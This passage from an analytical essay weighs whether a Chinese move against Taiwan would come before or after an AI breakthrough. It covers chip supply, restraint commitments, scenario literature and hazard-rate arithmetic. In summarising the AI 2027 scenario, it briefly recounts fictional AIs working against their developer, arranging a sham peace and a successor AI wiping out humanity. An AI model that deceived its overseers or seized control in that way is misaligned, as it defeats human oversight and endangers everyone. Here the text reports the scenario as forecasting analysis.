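| Blockade | 164 | 116 | 29% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. Moving production to Arizona most weakens the American motive to resist a blockade, which would be easier for the PLA than a landing. It would also let American companies endure a long blockade, so a president would face less pressure to fight quickly or give in.

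A Chinese attack before the Arizona factories are ready would do more damage to American AI than a later one, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argued, but a later attack might meet less American resistance. A Chinese leader who mainly wanted Taiwan would probably care more about whether American forces defended it than about how many chips American companies had, so the factories would give him a reason to wait.

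Beijing would have even more reason to wait if Washington adopted the policy proposed in *A Second Island Chain Strategy for Asia* (Kavanagh 2026). Jennifer Kavanagh, of the think tank Defense Priorities, wants the United States to state clearly that it will not intervene over Taiwan and to pull most of its forces back from China's coast. She would make most of the changes by 2030 and finish by 2035. The plan would probably lower the risk of a war between China and the United States, as she intends, but Beijing would also see that an invasion would be safer in 2031 than in 2027.

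### Would Washington use its lead to coerce China?

If Washington plans to negotiate later from strength, Beijing has reason to fear those talks, which is another example of the commitment problem. With a large enough lead in AI, Washington might demand that China give up the use of force against Taiwan, or it might recognize the island as a state and station troops there, knowing that the PLA could do little about it.

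Some Chinese commentators already read American policy this way. Beijing Review, a state-run magazine, called the 2025 National Security Strategy markedly more aggressive on Taiwan. It quoted the strategy as calling for "overwhelming military superiority", although the English text has "military overmatch" and qualifies it with "ideally". The magazine's wording, which may have been translated into Chinese and back, is harsher than the original.

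Lutnick told the friendly government of Taiwan that it might lose American protection if it did not move its most valuable industry. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder how the same administration would treat a rival it no longer feared.

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to make the Soviet Union disarm, which is somewhat reassuring. But it had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe. The United States has never had the kind of advantage that superintelligence might bring, so its past behavior is a weak guide to what it would do with one.

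Fear of coercion can leave both countries worse off. In Root's basic game of the AGI race, China and the United States would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotage, whatever the other does. Adding AI "wonder weapons" or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the game even less stable. Over Taiwan, Beijing might build up the PLA faster because it fears a dominant America. American officials would then point to the build-up as proof that waiting was too dangerous.

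### Promises that Beijing might believe

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask whether Washington could break this cycle by proving in advance that it would not use powerful AI to threaten China's survival, which they call "trampling". They consider several kinds of commitment. A commitment is credible only if an aggressive American government would lose more by breaking it than it would gain from trampling its rivals, and that gain could be enormous.

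| Commitment | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises | Breaking them would damage America's reputation | A dominant America might not care |
| Spending that shows good intentions | Washington pays a large cost whatever it does later | An aggressive government would pay it too |
| Escrow | Washington forfeits assets if it breaks its word | The assets may be worth too little |
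| Limits built into AI systems | Models lack dangerous abilities or refuse to use them | China could not rule out secret models |
| Active shields | Weapons can fire only in response to aggression | Engineers would have to define aggression for a machine |
| Automatic degradation | Key American assets lock or self-destruct after an American first strike | Far outside current policy |

Spending does not prove that a government intends restraint. Governments can often show that they are serious by spending more than a bluffer would. But a government that secretly planned to dominate China would spend even more to avoid a preventive war than a restrained government would, because an early war would ruin its plan.

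Escrow is more promising because Washington would get the assets back, or keep using them, only if it kept its commitments. For example, the United States could keep some of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If it attacked China, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Money would work less well. Today $300 billion is about 1% of American output, but if AI made the economy ten times larger, it would be 0.1%, and an aggressive president might accept the loss. With powerful AI, the United States might also be able to take back whatever it had placed in escrow.

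The paper's more practical proposals include regular diplomacy, officials with a record of restraint, and respect for sovereignty written into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. Congress could also take more control over first strikes, but the law would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not cover a first strike with AI weapons, which could involve no soldiers and be over in a day. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm Beijing, which might take them as a sign that such weapons were coming.

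Patell and Guest do not think any of the practical measures would be enough on its own. If China were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, even a large combination of them might fail without technical breakthroughs. Patell and Guest are more hopeful if Chinese leaders have some of the doubts described earlier, which is the more likely case. Washington would then only need to reduce those leaders' fear below the point at which war seemed worthwhile, and perhaps only until China caught up.

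That second case is closer to the evidence about Beijing in late 2026, so modest reassurance could help. But the paper's kind of restraint would not settle anything about Taiwan, because it covers threats to a country's survival. The United States could keep every such promise and still use its AI lead to permanently prevent China from gaining control of the island. A general respect for sovereignty would not help either, because someone would have to tell an AI system whose sovereignty to respect in the strait. The paper cites the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 as an American pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, but in the same document Beijing declared Taiwan a province of China, and Washington acknowledged that position without endorsing it.

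### Surviving the race instead of winning it

Two RAND proposals try to make a sudden attack less tempting without relying mainly on promises. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the Cold War, when both superpowers eventually had nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attacks and to develop ways of countering an enemy's new AI weapons. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race to AGI unfolds and to leave American leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

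This would suit a government that expects AI progress but cannot predict it. If the United States could survive being second for a while, its leaders would have less reason to panic, as some participants in the RAND exercises in effect did. The main difficulty is Taiwan. Washington can disperse data centers and build spare ones, but until about 2030 it cannot do the same with most of the factories that supply their chips. If it hardened everything else, the supply line through Taiwan would still be the easiest part of American AI to hit.

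*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes an alternative to MAIM that Mazarr calls "Resilient Equilibrium". China and the United States would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Washington would improve its intelligence on Chinese AI and keep investing so that it never fell far behind. The largest part of the plan is making society more resilient, which includes protecting data centers, greatly improving cybersecurity and practicing running essential services during a disruption. Mazarr objects to MAIM because it relies on a constant threat to strike first, whereas nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike.

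Mazarr admits that there is too little trust between the two countries for promises alone to solve the problem. His plan also rests on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, and take years to change the balance of power, so no single moment would give either country a reason to attack. He accepts that a clear threshold, or even a widespread belief in one, could create such a moment. The November 2026 forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher within about a year make a sharp acceleration harder to dismiss, but they do not show that armies would change as quickly as software.

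His proposed pledge also does not clearly cover Taiwan. China could promise never to attack American AI, then blockade the island in the name of reunification, cutting off American developers' chips while insisting it had kept its word. For the pledge to help in the strait, the two governments would have to say whether it covers chip factories and shipping, but Beijing would probably not sign anything that treated Taiwan as part of America's AI industry.

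### The delay at Anthropic

American companies could make the race less frightening by slowing down. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended).

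In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project modeled Anthropic's delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its decision does not bind its competitors. If the same ratio held for longer delays, Anthropic would have to wait more than a year to postpone dangerous capabilities by a month.

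The three-day delay would not change any Chinese or American war plan. Beijing also has little reason to treat it as a promise, since the American government did not order it, Chinese officials cannot verify it, and Anthropic can end it at any time. A longer pause by every leading American company would matter more, but it would raise the fear, described in RAND's account of the AGI race, that slowing down could give the other country a decisive advantage. Washington would probably accept such a pause only if Chinese companies slowed down too and inspectors could confirm it.

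Amodei also announced that Anthropic was pausing the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, which could matter more to Beijing. If the pause lasted and other companies copied it, Chinese developers would have fewer new models to distill. Beijing might see the American lead growing and be less able to tell how large it was, even though Anthropic had acted out of caution.

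## How do scenario writers combine the two timelines?

Scenario writers have to decide what China would do about an American breakthrough, a question governments can leave open. Some writers make AI the cause of a crisis over Taiwan. Others have a war interrupt AI progress, and a few mainly note that both dates fall in 2027. A scenario can show which assumptions lead to a war, though it is not evidence that its events will happen. Later events can show which of those assumptions were wrong.

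### Taiwan in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, makes AI the source of the tension. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, competes with a Chinese rival, DeepCent. By mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its best models are about six months behind. China's leader starts to nationalize AI research and builds a giant data center beside a nuclear power plant. Some Party members want to blockade or invade Taiwan to eliminate the West's chip advantage, but China does neither in the early chapters. Instead, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. Washington responds with cyberattacks, and both countries move forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious.

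Action against Taiwan comes up again in August 2027, when AI systems do most AI research. American AI speeds up research 25-fold and Chinese AI only tenfold, and new export restrictions will probably widen the gap. TSMC still supplies more than 80% of American AI chips, so Chinese hawks urge action. The doves would rather try to steal another model. Beijing also asks for an arms control treaty, without success.

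The story then splits. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on despite signs that its AI is working against it. By November 2027 China is three months behind, and its leader understands that the United States could soon use AI to bring down his government. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. The Americans refuse, and he does not attack. Both countries build new weapons through 2028 on their AIs' advice. The AIs arrange a sham peace in 2029, and a successor they designed together wipes out humanity in 2030.

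In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain replaces its most dangerous model with a safer, weaker one and loses its lead. The president makes OpenBrain's American competitors sell it most of their compute, which leaves it with five times as much as China. By December 2027, China wants both countries to slow down and is considering war if it cannot get a slowdown. In the scenario, the Chinese "were prepping to invade Taiwan anyway". Diplomats discuss a war, a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but the two governments do nothing. The countries' AIs work out a treaty in July 2028, and chip factories start making chips that can run only AI that complies with it.

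Neither ending has a war over Taiwan, although the Chinese leader in the story holds most of the beliefs that Burdette and Demelash thought might lead someone to risk one. The scenario does not explain why the hawks lose the argument. One good reason would be that it was already too late for an attack. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, four months after the hawks argue for one. At the growth rate used earlier, American developers would still have about three-quarters of their planned compute four months into a chip cutoff.

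### The same group's other crises

The AI Futures Project does not treat peace in the strait as a firm prediction. It also runs tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, starting at about the point the scenario reaches in April 2027. The project says that most games end with superintelligence and all involve cyberattacks, that "sometimes Taiwan gets invaded", and that a few games end in a world war. Without a count of the games, nobody can turn these results into odds. The players also know that the exercise is about superintelligence, while real leaders might take months to accept that they are facing it.

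In its summary of the scenario, AI Futures Project writes that a race to superintelligence could end in war, a deal or "effective surrender". Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, makes the case for preventive action in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He writes that a country expecting to reach superintelligence second is in the position of Russia hearing that America will have nuclear weapons next year. Such a country can surrender or try something desperate to "flip the gameboard".

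The history behind his example is less alarming. The Soviet Union spied on the American program and tested its own bomb in 1949, without surrendering or attacking. It had time to do this because a few dozen atomic bombs would not have defeated it at once. Alexander's argument depends on the assumption that superintelligence would be decisive much sooner. Also, his example of a desperate Chinese move is an attack on American data centers, which would not involve Taiwan.

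AI Futures Project's next story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), also has a data center as the target. China steals a stronger American model and briefly takes the lead in November 2027. In December, Iranian drones hit an American company's data center in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. The governments then agree to shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute for several months. Taiwan plays no part. A data center is a more believable target than Taiwan for a country that wants quick results, for the same reason that sabotage is a more believable method. Kokotajlo thought the sequence was a little too fast and too optimistic, and that a world war might have followed instead.

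*AI 2040* is a plan for avoiding such a crisis. In it, China and the United States agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan, published in July 2026, would also make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Four months later, the group's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so the two governments might have less time to reach an agreement than the plan gives them.

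### Wars that come first

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* keeps most of the technical assumptions in *AI 2027* but changes the politics. A trade war in 2025 causes a depression, most AI companies fail, and the United States largely stops getting chips from Taiwan. China depends on old and smuggled chips and cannot keep up with OpenBrain. China invades Taiwan in late 2026, a year or two earlier than it had planned. The United States stays out, partly because it no longer imports much from the island. TSMC's engineers destroy their factory to prevent China from taking it, and replacement plants in America and China will take more than four years to build.

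AI keeps improving for a while because developers can still use their existing chips. In 2027 a Chinese model becomes somewhat better than DeepCent's best human researcher. But its copies think too much alike to replace a large research staff, so it only triples the speed of research. By the end of the year, progress has nearly stopped for lack of compute.

The author calls the story "semi-plausible" and does not think it the most likely future. The story's most useful idea is that China could start a war to gain compute and end up with none from TSMC. The story also shows how a war might delay superhuman AI, but it ends in December 2027, about three years before the new plants would open, so it doesn't cover what happens once chip supply recovers.

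The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers a war that has nothing to do with AI. Estimates of the damage to chip production vary enormously. One report it cites estimates that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. Someone in a discussion it cites predicted that world production of processors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. This prediction looks much too pessimistic now that TSMC makes 4-nanometer chips in Arizona.

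The post also describes how such a conflict might end. China could blockade the island or seize some outlying islands, then offer to stop in return for chips. Washington might relax its export controls, or give China access to technology from TSMC or from ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines. American leaders who did not expect AGI might see this as a small concession, or even as a new market for American companies. China could gain more compute from a limited conflict than from an invasion that wrecked the factories.

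The blog Bayesian Investor describes a conflict without fighting. In April 2028 the Chinese navy surrounds Taiwan and threatens to seize or sink any departing ship that refuses inspection. Aircraft leaving the island have to land on the mainland first. Taiwan complies, and its trade falls by only about 5%. The United States adds sanctions but does not use force. After six months of talks, Taiwan recognizes Beijing as its legitimate ruler and gives it a veto over new laws, in return for ten more years of self-government.

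The author gives a 25% chance of a negotiated agreement without casualties, and warns that the story may be too optimistic about the wisdom of both governments. It is also very optimistic about Taiwan's patience, since a democracy would have to give up its independence after losing a twentieth of its trade. China avoids seizing chips that it is not allowed to buy but hints that this will change, and the author admits being vague about who eventually gets the chips. AI has little to do with the blockade, but drones might, since China could decide to use force sooner if the United States seemed about to catch up in making them.

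Doomberg's *Flipping the Script* quotes a similar scenario by the analyst Freymann, in which China tightens its hold on Taiwan in small steps, none of which clearly justifies a war. AI chips continue to reach the United States at first, so Washington has to decide whether to escalate before it has lost anything. AI development might not slow in the early months of such a crisis, so a milestone due in six months could arrive on time while Chinese ships are still around the island.

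Taiwan hardly acts in most of these scenarios. In the comments on the forum post, one reader pointed out that Taiwan makes its own cruise missiles and worked secretly on nuclear weapons until the United States made it stop in the late 1980s. Another replied that a new attempt to build a bomb would probably cause the war it was meant to prevent. Neither possibility depends on AI, but a scenario that ignores Taiwan's choices leaves out one way a war could begin.

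### When the two dates simply meet

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, noted in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that people expected China to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027, about when he expected AGI. He thought the last stage of the race to AGI might take place during a world war. He compared Taiwan's chip industry to having most of the world's uranium deposits in Berlin in 1960. The comparison explains well why AI would raise the stakes of a crisis, but it doesn't explain why China would start one in 2027, since Berlin was worth fighting over in 1960 even without uranium and nobody invaded it.

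*AI 2027 versus World War 2027* imagines a Taiwan war joining the wars over Ukraine and Iran. The author thinks a long war in Iran would give China an opportunity by tying down American forces. The author worries most about a version in which China takes Taiwan, economic warfare bursts America's AI bubble, and Chinese AI leads the world by 2030 or earlier. A reader wanted the compute forecast for *AI 2027* to include the possibility that China cuts off Taiwan's supply and ends up with about as much compute as the United States. The earlier calculations do not support that within 20 months, because the United States kept more than twice as much compute as China in every case. But a financial crash could still slow American AI by stopping companies from building data centers or paying to train large models.

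Defense analysts tend to start from politics and military strength. IISS's *Deterrence Failure in a Cross-Strait Conflict* has three scenarios, one of which, "The Unexpected Crisis," takes place in 2027. In it, China imposes a blockade while its economy is growing and the country is going through a political transition. The United States will probably intervene, and neither side has a clear military or technological advantage. China's largest attack, a full-scale invasion, comes in another scenario. Its leaders expect the United States to fight, and the military balance does not clearly favor China, but they have become more willing to take risks. A war can therefore start in these scenarios without a decisive AI lead.

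The stories with a definite crisis differ more in what starts it than in when it happens.

| Scenario | Crisis | What starts it | Taiwan's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | August to December 2027, no war | American lead in AI | Supply continues |
| AI Futures Project's story of competing AIs | December 2027, attack on a data center | Fear of American superintelligence | Not involved |
| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | Late 2026, invasion | Old ambition, hurried by a shortage of compute | Engineers destroy the factory |
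| Bayesian Investor | April 2028, blockade | Beijing's claim to rule Taiwan | Still produced, future owner unclear |
| *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* | Around 2027, world war | American forces busy elsewhere | Island falls to China |

### What had happened by December 2026

*AI 2027* has predicted the technology well so far. It put China's share of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 at about 12% and the United States' share at 70%, while Epoch AI estimates about 10% and 72%. Chinese models are some months behind American ones, as in the scenario. The Stimson Center reports that factories in Taiwan still make about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, so the United States also looks likely to depend heavily on TSMC in August 2027, as the scenario describes. The story's superhuman AI researcher appears around the same time, which is close to the date its writers now forecast.

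The scenario's political predictions have been less accurate. By this point in the story, Beijing is merging its AI companies' research and looking for every chip it can get. In reality, Chinese companies still compete with one another and give models away, and Beijing has left 600,000 American chips in Hong Kong. The fictional governments still fail to begin serious talks in August 2027, whereas Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for AI safety in September 2026. Nobody outside the Party can say whether its members have discussed blockading Taiwan over chips. But the fictional hawks' argument depends on China's leaders being in a hurry, and the public evidence does not show that they are.

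Events have contradicted *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* much more thoroughly. American AI companies did not collapse, the United States did not lose its supply from TSMC, and China had not invaded by December 5, 2026. The United States and Taiwan reached a trade agreement rather than drifting apart (USCC, *China Bulletin*, 2026). China did step up its drone operations against Taiwan and test ways of deceiving Taiwan's defenders. These actions could be preparation for an invasion or a blockade, or just pressure on Taipei, so they don't help much in choosing between the scenarios.

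Bayesian Investor dates the blockade to April 2028, so it is too early to judge. That date is three months after Taiwan's presidential election and a month before the new president takes office, close to the period that American officials now fear most. Wars in Ukraine and Iran had already begun when *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* appeared, but China has not taken the opportunity described there.

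### What odds did bettors give an invasion?

The forum post quotes odds from Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Bettors gave a 22% chance that China would invade Taiwan by the end of 2027, and a 37% chance that it would do so before 2030. The author thought 22% was a bit high, and did not think these markets counted blockades. Bettors in other markets gave higher odds for a more limited conflict.

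These prices are out of date. The post gives Xi's age as 72, so it was written between June 2025 and June 2026. Officials told Reuters in October 2026 that an invasion before 2028 was looking less likely, and much of the period the bet covered has passed without one.

The prices are easier to reuse as a hazard, meaning the yearly rate at which something happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is constant at h, the chance of getting through t years without the event is

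e^(−ht).

The bet had 1.5 to 2.5 years left when the author wrote, so a 22% chance by the end of 2027 implied a hazard rate of 10 to 17% a year. At that rate, the chance over the remaining 13 months would be about 10 to 16%, even before allowing for the more reassuring news from American officials.

For the two years after that, the prices implied a 19% chance of invasion if China had not already invaded, since (37 − 22) / (100 − 22) is about 0.19. That is about 11% a year, so bettors evidently expected some danger to remain after 2027.

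### Which would come first?

Suppose that a war has a hazard of 5% a year and an AI milestone has a hazard of 25%. In any short period, the milestone is then five times as likely to arrive as the war is to begin. If both hazards stay constant, the chance that war comes first is

war hazard / (war hazard + milestone hazard),

which is 5/30, or about 17%.

These inputs are illustrative, and the 5% is lower than the old betting prices implied. The calculation also assumes that the approaching milestone does not affect the risk of war, but whether it does is the question at issue. If the milestone frightened Beijing enough to double the risk of war, the chance of war coming first would be 10/35, or about 29%. If Beijing preferred to wait and the risk fell by half, the chance would be about 9%.

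| Case | War hazard | Milestone hazard | Chance war comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither affects the other | 5% | 25% | 17% |
| Approach of the milestone doubles the war hazard | 10% | 25% | 29% |
| Approach of the milestone halves the war hazard | 2.5% | 25% | 9% |
| Slower AI progress | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| Slower AI progress and a higher war hazard | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| The AI Futures Project's November forecasts | 5% | 38–92% | 5–12% |

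The last row uses the group's 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Delaying AI would leave much more time for a war. If superintelligence were delayed until 2040, as in the group's plan, and the chance of a war over Taiwan stayed at 5% a year, the total chance of one before then would be nearly 50%.

Neither hazard is constant. American officials think Beijing wants to see the result of Taiwan's January 2028 election, so the risk of war may be low in 2027 and higher afterwards. Suppose the war hazard is 2% in 2027 and 10% from 2028 onward. With a milestone hazard of 25%, war comes before the milestone about 24% of the time. With a milestone hazard of 50%, it does so about 11% of the time, because the milestone will often have arrived before 2028.

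### Why multiplying the odds misleads

In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders included the risk of a war over Taiwan in a forecast of what they called transformative AGI. They multiplied the odds of ten steps and got a 0.4% chance of it by 2043. For one step, they estimated a 70% chance that no war, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, would derail progress. Leaving that step out would have raised the result only to about 0.6%. Most of their pessimism came from their views on computing costs and algorithms. AI has since advanced much faster than a forecast like theirs would suggest.

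They estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded, and counted only wars that came before AGI or 2043, which is more careful than multiplying two separate forecasts. Someone who borrowed their 70% chance of avoiding such a war for a forecast about 2027 would lose both safeguards. A 30% risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 1.8% a year, so the discount for a milestone expected within a year should be about 2%, not 30%.

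If the annual hazard is 5% for a war and 25% for the milestone, and neither affects the other, the chance that the milestone arrives within three years and before any war is about 49%. Over those three years, the milestone has a 53% chance of arriving if nothing interrupts it, and there is an 86% chance of no war. Multiplying the two mistakenly gives 45%, because it leaves out cases where the milestone arrives first and a war follows within the three years.

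Even that figure is based on the assumption that a war would end AI progress for the rest of the three years. American developers would keep the chips they already had, so a war would probably slow them down without stopping them. If a war reduced the milestone hazard from 25% to 10%, the chance of reaching the milestone within three years would be about 51%, only about two percentage points lower than with no risk of war.

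Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the events are independent. Domino Theory's *The Feedback Loop Driving the Taiwan Crisis* describes influence in both directions. AI agents could affect the strait by giving an army an advantage in making decisions, and events in the strait could change the direction of AI. A single condition could also make both events more likely. For example, an intense rivalry between Washington and Beijing might speed up AI spending while making a crisis over Taiwan harder to settle.

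Suppose the future is equally likely to be tense or calm. In the tense future, the annual hazard is 9% for a war and 40% for the milestone. In the calm one, the hazards are 1% and 10%. The averages are still 5% and 25%. Over three years, the overall chance is 13% for a war and 48% for the milestone. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance that both happen, but the correct figure is nearly 9%, even if neither event affects the other, because both are much more likely in the tense future.

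A forecaster can avoid much of this by estimating the chance of reaching the milestone separately with and without a war. If there is a 10% chance of a war early in the year, and the chance of reaching the milestone that year is 50% without a war and 30% with one, the overall chance is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 30%, or 48%. The forum post asked AI forecasters for estimates of this kind.
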